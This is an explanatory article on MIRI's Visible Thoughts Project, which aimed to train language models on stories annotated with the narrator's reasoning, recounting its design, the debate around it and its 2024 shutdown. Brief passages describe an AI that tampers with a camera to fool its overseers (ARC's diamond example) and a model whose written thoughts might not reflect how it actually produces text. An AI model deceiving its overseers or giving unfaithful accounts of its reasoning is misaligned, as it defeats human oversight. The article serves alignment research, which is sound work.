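# MIRI's Visible Thoughts Project: a bounty for stories annotated with the narrator's reasoning

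## What MIRI proposed in 2021 and why

The Visible Thoughts Project was an attempt to make language models easier to understand by training them on stories annotated with the storyteller's reasoning. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, announced the project in November 2021 and offered $1.2 million for such stories. MIRI closed it in May 2024 without the dataset it had planned. MIRI (2024) described the idea in the closing notice as a longshot that had still seemed relatively promising.

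### MIRI, GPT-3 and AI Dungeon

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to speed up the development of AI. He then came to fear that future systems would surpass human intelligence and endanger humanity, and from 2005 the institute worked on that danger instead. The problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want is now called AI alignment. Much of MIRI's research before 2021 was theoretical, with papers on decision theory and on how to design an agent that lets people correct it. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, a survey of the field, describes the institute's attitude as a security mindset, the view that a powerful AI will end in ruin unless people know exactly what they are doing, probably in formal mathematics.

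Paying people to write fantasy adventures was unusual for MIRI. MIRI did so because of what language models could and couldn't do at the time.

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. The model MIRI had most in mind was GPT-3, which OpenAI released in June 2020. It has 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and OpenAI trained it on about 570 gigabytes of text. Given the opening of a story, GPT-3 could continue it in fluent English for paragraphs. It was much worse at common sense, and it could take in only about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, so it soon could no longer use the start of a long story.

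AI Dungeon turned this ability into a game. Nick Walton, who worked in a deep-learning laboratory at Brigham Young University, built the first version at a hackathon in March 2019 using GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor. He had recently played Dungeons & Dragons, in which a dungeon master (DM) describes an imaginary world, the players say what their characters do, and the DM tells them what happens next. Walton wondered whether a language model could act as the DM. The December 2019 version let players type any action, and more than 100,000 people played it within a week. In July 2020 paying players got a version that ran on GPT-3. Reviewers loved the freedom but complained that the game didn't keep track of earlier events and jumped abruptly from one subject to another.

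Suppose the game tells a player that a door is locked. A human DM could explain why, for instance that the innkeeper has the key and the player needs a reason to return to the inn. With GPT-3, the only complete account was the arithmetic over its billions of parameters, and no programmer had written a rule about doors. Asking the model for its reasons would not have settled the question, since its answer would have been more predicted text. Researchers who studied the insides of networks could sometimes work out what a single neuron responded to, but according to *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, methods at that level were no help with a question like whether an AI is trying to kill us.

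### The hypothesis

MIRI proposed that language models "can be made more understandable" by "training them to produce visible thoughts". It added that the models might also become more capable, "though this is not the goal". MIRI planned to test the idea by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. The dataset would be text adventures that include the dungeon master's thoughts at every step.

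"Visible" meant visible to the people who build or operate the system; the player would see only the story. The thoughts were to cover what had just happened in the imaginary world, what was about to happen, what the player was probably paying attention to, and where the tension in the plot lay. MIRI insisted that the thoughts play an active part in producing the story, rather than serve as commentary on a finished one.

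For example, in MIRI's own sample, the player's character is at a school of magic, hears a shout and asks a roommate, Lior, about it. The DM first reasons that a student named Morven is shouting after running into a zombie. Lior recognizes the voice and knows that Morven does fire magic, but doesn't know about the zombie, so Lior will worry about a fire. Lior will also speak honestly, being on good terms with the player's character. The DM then writes the line that the player reads, in which Lior hopes that Morven isn't about to burn the place down.

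MIRI hoped that a model trained on enough of this data would write its own thoughts, then story text that followed from them. An untrained observer could read the thoughts and predict where the story was going. If the observer replaced the thought about Lior's friendship with one about a grudge, Lior's next line should become unfriendly. If Lior stayed just as friendly, the thoughts would not be shaping the text. MIRI made this kind of intervention part of the goal because it would verify that different thoughts lead to different, sensible text.

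On its later page for prospective writers, MIRI described the aim more loosely, as teaching a system like GPT-3 to tell a story and also to tell how the story came about. That description would include explanations made up afterwards, which the original announcement ruled out.

### Why readable thoughts, and why stories

Nate Soares, who led MIRI at the time, wrote the announcement. He began by observing that many alignment proposals depend on getting human-readable thoughts out of neural networks, and he pointed to a survey by Evan Hubinger and to work by Paul Christiano, Chris Olah and Jan Leike, all prominent alignment researchers. Some of these proposals rely on people inspecting an AI's thinking closely enough to catch early signs of deception. Others need the AI's thoughts to resemble human ones, at least step by step, so that developers can train them against the thoughts of real people.

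Soares did not have much hope for such plans, "for a variety of reasons" that he did not state. His general outlook was bleak and fairly urgent. In the preface to *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a chat transcript from September 2021, he puts the odds of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070 at around 85%. But he and Yudkowsky still wanted evidence of how far one could get modern systems to "factor their cognition through human-interpretable visible intermediates", as MIRI put it.

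MIRI chose stories for two reasons, both of which made the test easier. First, English paragraphs were among the most impressive things AIs could produce in 2021, and models already wrote interactive fiction with modest success, so the test would draw on one of their strengths. Second, storytellers can explain their reasoning unusually well. Most people can't say how they recognize a face, but an introspective author can say a good deal about why a character says a line, and can write those reasons down before writing the line.

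This choice made the experiment feasible but limited what it could establish. Success would have shown that a model can plan a fantasy story in readable English, a task with no incentive to hide anything. Soares accepted that the technique would have to generalize well beyond that before it could play any role in aligning AGI. Failure would have been even harder to interpret. MIRI thought it plausible that GPT-3 would be unable to use the data at all, so a null result might mean only that the model was too weak. In that case, MIRI said, GPT-4 or a later system might be able to use the data, and the dataset would already be available. Soares also warned that the researchers whose plans he cited did not necessarily think the experiment would test what they were unsure about.

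*(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* described the project in one sentence and commented, "Seems reasonable enough". It mistakenly described the data as stories whose characters think out loud. The thoughts belong to the dungeon master, who knows about the zombie when the character Lior does not.

### Two other ways to find out what a model is thinking

MIRI distinguished its proposal from Circuits, the research program in which Chris Olah and colleagues looked directly inside neural networks to see how they work. MIRI called its own project less ambitious. It would treat the network as a black box and train it to output readable intermediate text, without constraining how the network produced that text internally. Soares did not claim that this approach was more promising. MIRI had said for years that Circuits-style work deserved as much money as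 anyone could usefully spend on it, and it saw visible thoughts as another direction in which progress might be possible.

Without examining the network's internals, a reader could not tell whether it predicted the thoughts by one process and the story by another. The intervention test partly addresses this problem because it would reveal thoughts that had no effect on the story, but it would not reveal reasoning that shaped the story without appearing in the text.

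The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a Berkeley nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano in April 2021, took the opposite approach in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), published a month after MIRI's announcement. The paper describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the security camera will show after each possible plan, then carries out a plan whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some plans would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would still look fine. But to predict that footage correctly, the AI must in some sense "know" about the tampering, and the problem is to train it to report what it knows.

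The natural first attempt is to add a part that answers questions, which ARC calls the reporter, and train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answers. Christiano and colleagues show that the resulting reporter might translate the AI's own knowledge into human terms, but it might instead predict what a human would believe after watching the footage and give that as its answer. Both kinds of reporter give identical answers to the training questions, so training cannot distinguish them. Their answers differ only when the footage fools people, which are the cases the reporter was meant to handle.

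ARC wanted a training method that its researchers could not find a counterexample to, even when they imagined an AI that understands the world in concepts quite unlike ours. ARC summarized the difficulty as learning to map between the AI's model of the world and a human's. MIRI's project tried to make this mapping easier by encouraging a model to plan in human terms from the start, and did not attempt to solve the worst case.

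But ARC's counterexample also applies to MIRI's plan. A model trained on human-written thoughts learns to produce what a human DM would write at that point. It may not rely on those thoughts to write the story, and if it imitates a thoughtful DM well, its output would look the same either way.

### The search for people who could run things

MIRI wanted both the dataset and people who could carry out projects like it. Soares wrote that he knew of no plan for a very good future that had much hope in it, and he did not claim that a story dataset would change that. MIRI did have a handful of ideas with what he called a shred of hope, several of them Yudkowsky's, but it lacked people to carry them out. Soares and Yudkowsky considered the capacity to execute projects of this kind "the current limiting bottleneck on MIRI".

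MIRI was looking for a rare kind of person, someone who could lead and manage, could grasp after relatively little time with Yudkowsky what made one of his ideas worth trying, and could then develop it without constant correction. MIRI compared this to the familiar difficulty of finding good founders, but its search was more restricted because founders usually bring their own project, and MIRI needed someone who would take to an existing one.

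So the bounty was also a recruitment test. Producing the stories at scale meant finding introspective writers, coordinating them and keeping the quality up, and anyone who managed that would have shown the ability MIRI was short of. In the announcement, MIRI told readers that anyone good at this would likely get a job offer, and that more prizes might follow if the first went well. Soares thought even a failure might have some value if MIRI learned from it what it was doing wrong and how to find such people more effectively.

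A later comment by a MIRI employee gives this diagnosis some support. Looking back over the institute's past efforts during its 2025 fundraiser, the employee wrote that projects "pretty much only have a shot at all" when they have an owner with a clear and ambitious vision (MIRI, 2025). The comment was about MIRI's work in general, but the bounty was supposed to find an owner of this kind.

### The private attempt and the worry about capabilities

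MIRI had first tried to do all this quietly. The hypothesis mentioned in parentheses that models might become more capable, which concerned MIRI because it feared powerful AI. Soares found it plausible that training on annotated stories would improve a model's performance. Its plots might be more coherent, sustain tension better, and keep the facts of the imaginary world consistent from one step to the next. Players of AI Dungeon would have welcomed these improvements, but training a model to reason before writing might also make it better at other tasks.

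The risk of making models more capable was hard to separate from the possible benefit to alignment. MIRI wanted thoughts that helped produce the text, and such thoughts are likely to affect its quality. If the method generalized far enough to help with alignment, any gain in ability would probably spread too.

MIRI's policy for such cases was to try the work privately in-house first, and to go public only if the benefits for alignment outweighed the likely boost to capabilities. Its private attempt in mid-2021 went too slowly. MIRI said it also opened the project up after only a few months because other groups were already publishing related explorations and results, and because the plausible gains in capability looked relatively modest. Secrecy had little benefit by then, and it kept out people MIRI didn't yet know but hoped to find. In November 2021 MIRI published the format, the training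 plan and the prize money together. It invited the alignment researchers whose ideas it hoped to test to suggest changes on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the field's discussion takes place.

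## How a run was written and how a model was to learn from it

MIRI's published format divided a story into steps, each consisting of one exchange between the dungeon master and the player. A run told a complete story in about a thousand steps. Writers could choose any genre, and the plot could be very simple. MIRI asked only that the story's world respond coherently to what the characters did.

### The six parts of a step

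MIRI's guide for writers put the parts of a step in a fixed order. A step opens with pre-prompt thoughts, in which the DM assesses the situation and works out what should happen next. These thoughts make up most of a run. The story prompt follows, always in the second person and the present tense ("you step through the gate"). The DM can leave some details until the prompt. In one of the guide's examples, the DM first decides that a magical creature will appear in the woods, and specifies that it is a centaur only when writing the story prompt.

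Post-prompt thoughts record details the DM may need later. For example, the DM notes that the forest has centaurs in it, because they should still be there if the player's character returns. Often there is nothing to note, and this part stays empty.

Next the player types an action, usually short and often ungrammatical. If the meaning isn't obvious, the DM works it out in the post-action thoughts. One player in the guide types only "get closer", without specifying who should approach what. The DM takes this to mean that the protagonist approaches some trees, probably cautiously. The last part, the outcome, restates the action as a piece of the story. For example, "I try to run" becomes "You try to run".

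The DM also has to make sense of players dodging instructions. When the centaur asks the protagonist's name and the player doesn't give the real one, the DM remembers from an earlier step that the protagonist is called Jack and concludes that the player is hiding the name and hasn't just forgotten it.

### Watsonian and Doylist thoughts

MIRI named the two main kinds of thought after the narrator and the author of the Sherlock Holmes stories. Watsonian thoughts are reasoning inside the fictional world, and Doylist thoughts are reasoning about the story or the person playing it. If Holmes and Watson ran into a thief in an alley, Watson would explain that the thief was on the way back from the pub. Doyle would explain that the characters were stuck and needed a clue, and that the story could use some action. MIRI expected a good DM to use both kinds.

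MIRI's original format left Watsonian thoughts in plain text and put Doylist ones in parentheses. Square brackets marked facts that the DM would need much later, such as a character's name or an item the protagonist had picked up. Writers could combine the marks. For example, a note that the quest should be of medium length got both parentheses and square brackets, because it was about the story and also worth remembering. Writers could also use curly braces when the DM noticed that the story had no obvious way forward and backed up to rethink it. The later guide replaced most of the punctuation with colors and underlined the facts to remember.

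Some would-be writers found the marks a nuisance. One LessWrong commenter who tried the format had to stop and reconsider each thought to decide which brackets it needed, and this extra thinking went unrecorded. The same commenter pointed out that a DM's real thinking doesn't come as a bulleted list and often isn't in words.

### The zombie academy, line by line

MIRI's sample about the school of magic shows how closely the thoughts and the story could fit. The table follows its first two steps.

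| What the DM thinks | Kind of thought | What the player reads |
|---|---|---|
| The story is just starting, so the player needs some backstory and a role | Doylist | A long opening: it is the first day of classes, and the player's character arrived late last night and missed the tour |
| The first sign of the zombie attack should be a surprise | Doylist | A shout in the distance as the character reaches breakfast |
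| The player's question, "What was that?", is for Lior | Watsonian, after the action | The outcome adds that the character is speaking to Lior |
| Lior has met the other students and knows who is shouting | Watsonian | Lior names Morven |
| Morven is an aggressive Fire mage | Fact to remember | Lior mentions Fire magic and worries about the building |
| Lior doesn't know about the zombie | Watsonian | Lior says nothing about zombies |

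The DM also infers backstory from details in earlier story prompts and uses it to write the next one. In the first prompt, Lior leads the way to breakfast. In the second step, the DM concludes from this that Lior arrived earlier and took the tour, and therefore knows people.

In one thought that has no visible effect yet, the DM has decided that Morven will attack the zombie with fire, out of the protagonist's sight. The player can't know this, but someone reading the thoughts could reasonably expect smoke or a burned zombie within a few steps.

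### Thirty million words

MIRI expected each step to have about 250 words of thoughts, 50 words of story prompt, and an action of 2 to 20 words. At roughly 300 words a step, a run of 1,000 steps comes to 300,000 words, most of which the player would never see. MIRI estimated that a skilled author would take about two months to write a run. It guessed that it needed around 100 runs, or 30 million words, which it estimated would take 20 author-years. Some commenters argued for many shorter runs instead.

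At about six characters a word, 30 million words is some 180 megabytes, roughly a three-thousandth of the text used to train GPT-3. Fine-tuning needs far less data than training from scratch, but nobody knew whether this would be enough.

One commenter had fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with about 6 billion parameters, on a collection of Tumblr posts about four times the size of MIRI's planned dataset. More data was still improving the model, and it still sometimes misunderstood the site's slang. According to this commenter, models get the general idea of a new kind of text from fairly little data, but then tend to fail at random some percentage of the time, rather than mastering some parts of the task and missing others. That would be a problem for visible thoughts, because a reader could get used to thoughts that fit the story and have no warning when they stopped fitting.

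### Training in two modes

MIRI planned to retrain a large existing model such as GPT-3 or Google's T5. It guessed that anything much weaker than GPT-3 would not make real use of the thoughts, though it was willing to train a smaller model of its own if it had to. A member of EleutherAI, a group that builds open language models, offered to do the training for free.

MIRI's initial idea was to give the model two modes. In the first, the model reads the story so far and predicts the DM's next thought. In the second, it reads the story so far plus that thought, and predicts the story prompt. Training adjusts the model to make the human writer's actual text more probable in each mode. For a single example, the two losses, the quantities that training tries to make small, are:

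L₁ = −log P₁(t | h)

L₂ = −log P₂(s | h, t)

Here h is the history of earlier thoughts, story prompts, actions and outcomes, or as many of the most recent ones as the model can take in, t is the human DM's next thought, and s is the story prompt that the human wrote after it. P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that the model assigns to a text in the first and second modes, and the vertical bar means "given". If the model gives the right text a probability of 1, the loss is zero. With natural logarithms, a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and one in a hundred gives 4.6. Since a model predicts text token by token, the loss for a whole thought is the sum of the losses for its tokens.

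To run a game, the model would write a thought in the first mode, then read it in the second mode and write the story prompt. The player's reply would become part of the history, and the cycle would repeat. MIRI's outline omitted the outcomes, which the model would also have to write.

GPT-3's limit of about 2,000 tokens, or some 1,500 words, meant that the history h could have covered at most five steps out of a thousand. The facts in square brackets were partly meant to address this. The format's designer explained on LessWrong that the writers were to leave themselves long-range notes, in the hope that a model could learn to do the same. But a note written 50 steps earlier would still be outside the window unless another program copied it back in, and the outline didn't include such a program.

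Losses of this kind reward a model for imitating everything in the data, including mistakes. In a longer sample run, the DM deliberately produces the sort of nonsense that AI Dungeon was known for, and the player objects with a special command, "Yo be real", and explains what went wrong. The scene was apparently meant to teach a model to accept correction. A commenter objected that a model trained on such scenes would also learn to produce the nonsense, and suggested that the DM instead write something sensible, have the player reject it anyway, and then comply.

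### What would count as success

MIRI planned to judge the trained model by two tests: whether the thoughts could be used to predict the story, and whether editing the thoughts could change the story "in a controllable way". It also hoped that observers could occasionally use the thoughts to explain why something happened.

The zombie academy would make a good test case. If an experimenter changes Morven from a Fire mage to an Ice mage, Lior should stop worrying about fire. That is fairly easy because a model could copy the word "fire", which appears in both the thought and the line. Changing what Lior knows would be more informative. If the experimenter adds to the thoughts that Lior saw the zombie, Lior should warn the protagonist about it, and a model would have to infer that.

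MIRI did not set a pass mark for either test or say what it would compare the results with. The prediction test needs a comparison because readers can often predict a story without seeing the thoughts. For example, they will expect trouble when they read about a distant shout at a school of magic. To show that the thoughts helped, MIRI would have needed to find that readers who saw them made better predictions than readers who saw only the story.

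Another commenter worried that the thoughts could lead readers to trust the model more than they should. GPT-3 was poor at common sense, but a model trained on these runs would write fluent common-sense reasoning because its training data was full of it. The commenter wanted evidence that the thoughts helped people in some practical way, such as by helping them predict when the model would fail.

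### Whether the thoughts would do any work

The main objection in the 2021 discussion was the same worry, that a model might predict the thoughts by one process and the story by another. The commenter who raised it spoke of "unrelated mechanisms" and compared the project with the work of Ought, a research organization that also wanted AI to predict people's reasoning. Ought had more detailed plans for making the reasoning necessary, for example by splitting a problem into smaller ones and combining the results into an answer.

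One reply was that the order matters, because a thought the model writes after the story text is a rationalization, a guess at how some DM might have justified that text. When the thought comes first, the model conditions the story on it. MIRI's second mode works this way, which is why t appears to the right of the bar in L₂.

But a model can make little use of a thought in its input. Training encourages the second mode to use the thought only as far as it helps predict the story prompt better than the history alone would. For an ideal predictor, the average improvement in L₂ is the conditional mutual information I(s; t | h), the information that t carries about s beyond what h provides. That information is large when the DM decides that the shouting student is a Fire mage named Morven, because nothing in the history would lead a model to guess this. If a player opens a door and finds the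 room everybody expected, the information is close to zero, and training doesn't encourage the model to use the thought.

Early evidence from mathematics was mixed. OpenAI had found that a model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of a set of math word problems when it wrote out a solution first, but only 5.2% when it was trained to give the answer directly. Other researchers, using a different set of math problems, found that models did worse when they wrote their own steps first. Even the favorable result may not carry over to fiction. A model that can't do a sum in one go needs the intermediate steps, whereas GPT-3 could already write a plausible line for Lior without any thoughts. MIRI had picked stories because models were good at them, but that ability could also have made it easier for a model to ignore the thoughts.

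A commenter proposed a cheap trial before anyone wrote thousands of pages. A computer can generate any number of long-division problems with worked solutions. Researchers could train one model on problems and answers, and another on problems, solutions and answers, then look at the second model's mistakes. If it often got the solution wrong but the answer right, it would have to be producing the two separately. The commenter admitted that this result would not settle anything about fiction, but it would be a bad sign for visible thoughts.

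Another reply relied on the intervention test, on the grounds that the mechanisms can't be unrelated if editing the thoughts changes the story in the expected way. One defender of the project went further, describing the idea as training the model so that the thoughts "do map onto the calculations going on inside the model". The two losses don't require that, since both reward only imitation of the human DM. Editing the thoughts would only show whether such a link had formed during training.

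A successful edit would also leave unexplained why the first mode wrote the thought about Lior's friendship. It would show only that the second mode reads that thought roughly as a person would. The model could settle on a plot twist internally and then write thoughts that lead up to it, and every edit would still work. Another reader asked whether having one model write thoughts and a second use them would reveal anything about either model's internal state. Strictly, it would not; at best, it would show that a readable text passed from the first to the second and affected the result.

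MIRI could have made the thoughts harder to ignore by hiding the history from the second mode, which would then have to write the story prompt from t alone. Anything specific to the scene would have to appear in the thoughts, where people could read it. The thoughts would be longer, since the DM would have to restate every name and fact needed for the next line.

One commenter worried that tying the story to the thoughts would make the story simpler. Another replied that the thoughts were meant to narrow the range of possible stories, but that this didn't require simpler ones. A thought that commits the DM to a realist novel about fifteenth-century France rules out a surrealist space opera, but the novel can be just as complex.

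### Thoughts written after the fact

A human writer could cause the same trouble as the model by thinking of a good line, writing it down, and then inventing the reasoning for it. Several commenters recommended something close to this. They wanted MIRI to pay people to annotate existing stories, which they thought would be quicker than writing new ones. One person who tried it found it much harder than thinking real thoughts and writing the story prompt that came out of them. Most of the work went into the thoughts, so starting from a finished story saved little.

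Invented reasoning would not necessarily weaken the link between thought and story in the trained model, and might even strengthen it, because a thought written to justify a line tends to reveal what the line will say. But it would damage the content of the thoughts, because the model would learn to announce a decision and attach a respectable reason without showing the alternatives a DM weighs beforehand. MIRI's guide discouraged this by telling writers that they didn't need a thought stating that the protagonist would meet a centaur, and should instead show the considerations that might lead to one.

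One suggested remedy was to have one person write the thoughts and another write the next piece of story, with no other communication between them. Two people had already done something similar when they wrote the longer sample. They took turns through action, thought and story prompt, so neither wrote both a thought and the story prompt that followed it. If a thought left out something important, the other writer noticed immediately. This arrangement checks that the thoughts contain enough to write from, though not that the first writer was really thinking them. That doesn't matter for training a model, which only needs thoughts that lead to the story. But under MIRI's later guide, two people could play the DM and the player, or one person could play both, and either way the same DM could write the thoughts and the story prompt.

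At least one participant, a LessWrong user called sd marlow who had attempted a short run, believed that the problem was real and argued that writers needed to capture their thinking "in real time". To this user, the examples MIRI was accepting looked like common-sense facts, spelled out because language models tended to miss them. Comments on the project's Discord server led sd marlow to suspect that writers were adding them afterward. That would have been hard to check from the finished runs.

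Another commenter suggested a way to test how hard this was. Before publishing a run, MIRI could hide the run's thoughts from a second team and pay that team to write its own, with a reward if judges mistook the new thoughts for the originals. The commenter doubted that they could tell the two apart.

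## The bounty, the writers and the shutdown

MIRI split the $1.2 million into two offers. It would pay $20,000 for each of the first ten runs it accepted, and it would pay $1 million for 100 more runs to anyone who could show that their production method would scale. Eliezer Yudkowsky or his delegates would decide on every run "entirely and unilaterally".

Anyone could write a run and send it in, though MIRI strongly recommended talking to its staff first. People who wanted support had to explain the idea in their own words and write four sample steps: two they considered good, one borderline and one bad. Promising applicants would get a 20-minute video call and might then get weekly check-ins, a desk in Berkeley, a small salary or money to hire writers. MIRI would deduct such costs from any prize, so someone who had spent $8,000 of MIRI's money on an accepted run would receive the other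 $12,000.

The organizer was to pay for the 100 runs out of the $1 million prize and keep whatever was left. MIRI was willing to pay before all 100 runs were finished, once it was satisfied with the process, and might split the money if several teams did equally well at about the same time.

Paying the full bounty would have been a large expense for MIRI, equal to between 16% and 22% of a year's spending, which ranged from $5.4 million to $7.7 million from 2019 to 2023. No outside funder is publicly known. MIRI named none in the announcement or when it closed the project, and on LessWrong it described the dataset as something to spend "our budget" on.

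### What the work paid

The bounty for each of the first ten runs was $20,000. At the planned 1,000 steps a run and 300 words a step, that was $20 a step, or about 6.7 cents a word. The rate for the large batch was half that, $10 a step or about 3.3 cents a word, and it had to cover the organizer's share as well. Paying writers the earlier rate for the whole batch would have cost $2 million. At 2 cents a word, the writers would have cost $600,000, leaving the organizer $400,000 of the $1 million total.

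One LessWrong commenter thought 3.3 cents a word was too low to attract skilled writers, since most publications paid 6 to 10 cents. The commenter also said the project was so odd that most good writers would rather write ordinary short fiction, which at least helps their careers.

The pay was probably better than the rate per word makes it look, because MIRI hoped that experienced writers could write the thoughts down more or less as they came. One volunteer offered to write for a dollar a step because it sounded fun, provided someone else played the other role in the game.

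MIRI estimated that a run would take two months, so a writer in the large batch could earn up to $5,000 a month. But finishing 300,000 words in that time means writing about 7,000 words every working day. At 2,000 words a day, a run would take seven months and the writer would earn about $1,400 a month.

### Six hundred pages at a time

The length of the runs caused the longest argument. Stella Biderman, the EleutherAI member who had offered to train the models for free, pointed out that a run was about 600 pages long, far more than the 2,048 tokens that models could then process at once. Biderman also expected a model to learn more from many short, varied stories than from a few long ones, because language models tend to overfit on repetitive data, learning its peculiarities instead of the general pattern.

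MIRI gave three reasons for wanting long runs, mainly that they are easier to write per step. An author with 1,000 steps can start with zombies attacking a school and make things up along the way, whereas one with only 100 has to reach a satisfying end quickly without knowing what the player will do. MIRI said this difficulty was why it hadn't produced a complete short run as an example.

MIRI's second reason was its concern about future AI systems that could read and plan over whole books. Its third was that players already wanted stories that stayed coherent for hours. MIRI thought the technique would matter only if other developers found it useful enough to adopt, and that longer coherence was the most likely reason they would.

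Biderman answered the first point by considering all the potential writers instead of a single author. Far more people can write 60 pages than 600, so it should be easier to find 1,000 people for the shorter job than 100 for the longer one. If someone gives up halfway, the project loses 30 pages instead of 300. Biderman also disputed that a model would generalize better from 100 big examples than from 10,000 small ones, and said that experience with training large models suggested the opposite.

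Biderman seems to have been right about how to organize the project. Even if MIRI's argument about plot held for every author, the project could still have too few authors. MIRI had a reasonable case for planning around what future models would be able to read, but it didn't need to start with the longest stories. Biderman complained that the supposed pilot was "a multi-year million-dollar effort", and would have preferred a task less tied to Dungeons & Dragons.

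MIRI conceded on payment, saying it would be happy to get coherent short runs and would pay for them in proportion to their length. When pressed for a number, it suggested what it called a "non-binding handwave": $2,000 each for the first 50 runs of 100 steps, after which it might also want five longer ones.

Writers had a more immediate objection to the length. One called the offer a lottery because an author might write 600 pages and then find that MIRI didn't like them or that ten other people had finished first. A creative-writing teacher with a full-time job saw little hope of finishing before ten people who had no job. The teacher wanted to submit a sample and get a credible promise of payment for a full run of the same quality. If much of the money was still unspent eight months later, the teacher warned, it might be because people in the same position hadn't taken part.

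### Cheaper ways to get the data

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, suggested starting with data that cost almost nothing. His group had already tried adding metadata, such as book titles and web addresses, to the text on which it trained language models. It inserted these labels at random places, with markers at the start and end of each. Researchers could then use a label to tell the model what to write. They could also give the model a passage and compare the probabilities it assigned to different labels, for example to see whether it rated the *New York Times* or the message board 4chan as the more likely source.

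Kaplan reported that this "sort of works". Larger models linked labels and text more closely, and the labels helped filter out some of the most irrelevant text. But the results weren't immediately stunning, and the group moved on to other priorities.

This kind of label gives a text's source but no information about why an author chose the next line, so the experiment could not have tested MIRI's hypothesis. Kaplan argued for it on practical grounds: a model trained on cheap notes in its original training would already have learned the format before it was trained on the expensive ones, and MIRI would learn what sort of data was worth paying for.

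Kaplan also agreed with Biderman about short passages, and added that the benefit of fine-tuning typically grows roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data, so going from one run to ten helps about as much as going from ten to 100. A small set of short examples would soon have shown MIRI roughly what to expect from the rest, before it committed $1 million to them. Kaplan would also have kept the formatting simple and, like several other commenters, would have paid people to annotate existing books.

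Other commenters told MIRI to hire a company that collects human-written data for AI developers, such as Surge, Scale or Samasource, or to look on freelance sites and fan-fiction forums. One of them thought the job should be fairly easy and was disappointed to see so little progress. Another asked whether someone could claim the bounty by buying the dataset from such a company. Someone replying to Kaplan argued for paying people anyway, because learning to collect rich human data on a large scale was probably the most valuable part of the project.

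### Plenty of writers, few organizers

One volunteer proposed a team of three or four who would coordinate online and split the $20,000. The same person also offered to recruit 10 to 20 part-time writers from role-playing communities and among students. Another volunteer set up a Discord server where writers and organizers could meet, and began working out how to share the credit.

But at least two of the people who offered to write said in the same comment that they were not suited to running the project. This is weak evidence, but it fits MIRI's view that it was short of people who could run things.

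The terms of the bounty discouraged some people from cooperating. One reader found the contest "really off-putting" and thought it set people against each other on work that was naturally collaborative. MIRI answered that the first ten prizes could go to different groups and that several groups might share the large contract. But it did not want everybody to band together for ten runs and then disband, even if that was the easiest way to get them, because the trial was meant to find a person or group who could go on to produce 100.

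### The first accepted run

In December 2021, MIRI published an FAQ that reduced the risk for writers. It offered $20 a step for partial runs of sufficient quality, for at least the first 5,000 steps it received from all writers combined. Writers who hadn't finished a story could therefore earn as much as $100,000 between them, half the money for the first ten runs.

The first payment on these terms came in January 2022. In a comment under *Visible Thoughts Project and Bounty Announcement* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Rob Bensinger of MIRI reported that a team led by a LessWrong user called Vanilla_cabs had submitted the first partial run to meet the standard. It had 266 steps, so the team would receive $5,320. The team was still extending the story, and Vanilla_cabs offered paid advice to other writers. With the team's permission, MIRI shared the run as a model and pointed readers to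 it in a newsletter.

The run arrived less than two months after the announcement, which was quick for a team that had to learn an unfamiliar format. But it was only about a quarter of the planned length, and MIRI had guessed that one author could write a whole run in two months. This gives some reason to doubt MIRI's estimate, though the comparison is rough because the team may have started late or worked in its spare time.

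There is little public record of the other participants. One LessWrong user joined when a friend asked for help with a thread of glowfic, fiction that several people write together online. The user was grateful for a way to take part in alignment research "more-or-less directly", and later asked how the project had gone over the past year. sd marlow, who had tried a short run, also noticed that updates seemed to appear only on Discord.

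### From prize to piecework

MIRI later replaced the contest with an arrangement much closer to ordinary freelance work. On its page for writers, MIRI offered $100 to anyone who read the guidelines carefully and submitted six to eight steps, plus an outline, under a page long, of the rest of the story. If the reviewers liked the sample, they would pay $50 for five more steps and give detailed feedback. Writers who passed got a contract at $10 a step, paid every month or every 100 steps. A run could now be as short as a few hundred steps.

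This was close to what the creative-writing teacher had asked for in 2021. Writers could find out after a few pages whether MIRI liked their work, and they didn't have to race for a limited number of prizes.

In *Open Thread 262* on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander relayed MIRI's offer of $100 for good first attempts. WritersWeekly also advertised the job to freelancers in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a listing that was open to new writers and set the length of a step at 250 to 450 words. At that length, the $10 for each step came to between 2.2 and 4 cents a word. MIRI bought all rights and could change and reuse a run without naming its author.

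The rate of $10 a step was the same as in the original $1 million batch, but writers no longer had to share it with an organizer. MIRI was now doing much of the organizer's job itself, with reviewers, project managers and a web application for submissions. The reviewers were so busy that MIRI asked writers on the page to send a reminder if they heard nothing for a few days. In 2021 MIRI had hoped that somebody else would build this operation and relieve its own staff.

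On March 14, 2023, MIRI announced that the "limited $20,000 prizes" were no longer available and that every new run would earn $10 a step. Writers whose runs it had approved for full production before January 2023 would keep their existing rate until they finished, so some long runs were apparently still under way more than a year after the first one. It is unclear from the notice whether MIRI had awarded all ten prizes or withdrawn the rest.

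Seven months later, on October 12, 2023, MIRI stopped recruiting writers and said it would reject any submissions after that date.

### The shutdown

MIRI announced in its May 2024 newsletter that it was closing the project, and added a notice dated May 31, 2024 to the original announcement. Its page for writers gives the date as May 31, 2023, which must be an error, because the same page includes the recruitment notice from October 2023.

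In the newsletter, MIRI said it had hoped for a new kind of training data and for someone who could build an organization to produce it, but "neither hope played out". Machine learning had also advanced, so a dataset that would have been useful in 2022 might no longer be useful if it arrived more than two years later, and alignment researchers were working to a deadline. MIRI thanked the "many writers and other support staff" who had contributed.

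The argument about time is hard to reconcile with MIRI's original defense of the long runs. In 2021 it said that if nobody could use the dataset yet, it could leave the data available as a challenge for later systems. Stronger models should therefore have made the dataset more useful. MIRI's 2024 position makes sense if researchers had since found other ways to study readable reasoning, or if finishing the runs would have taken too much more time and money. MIRI did not say which developments it had in mind.

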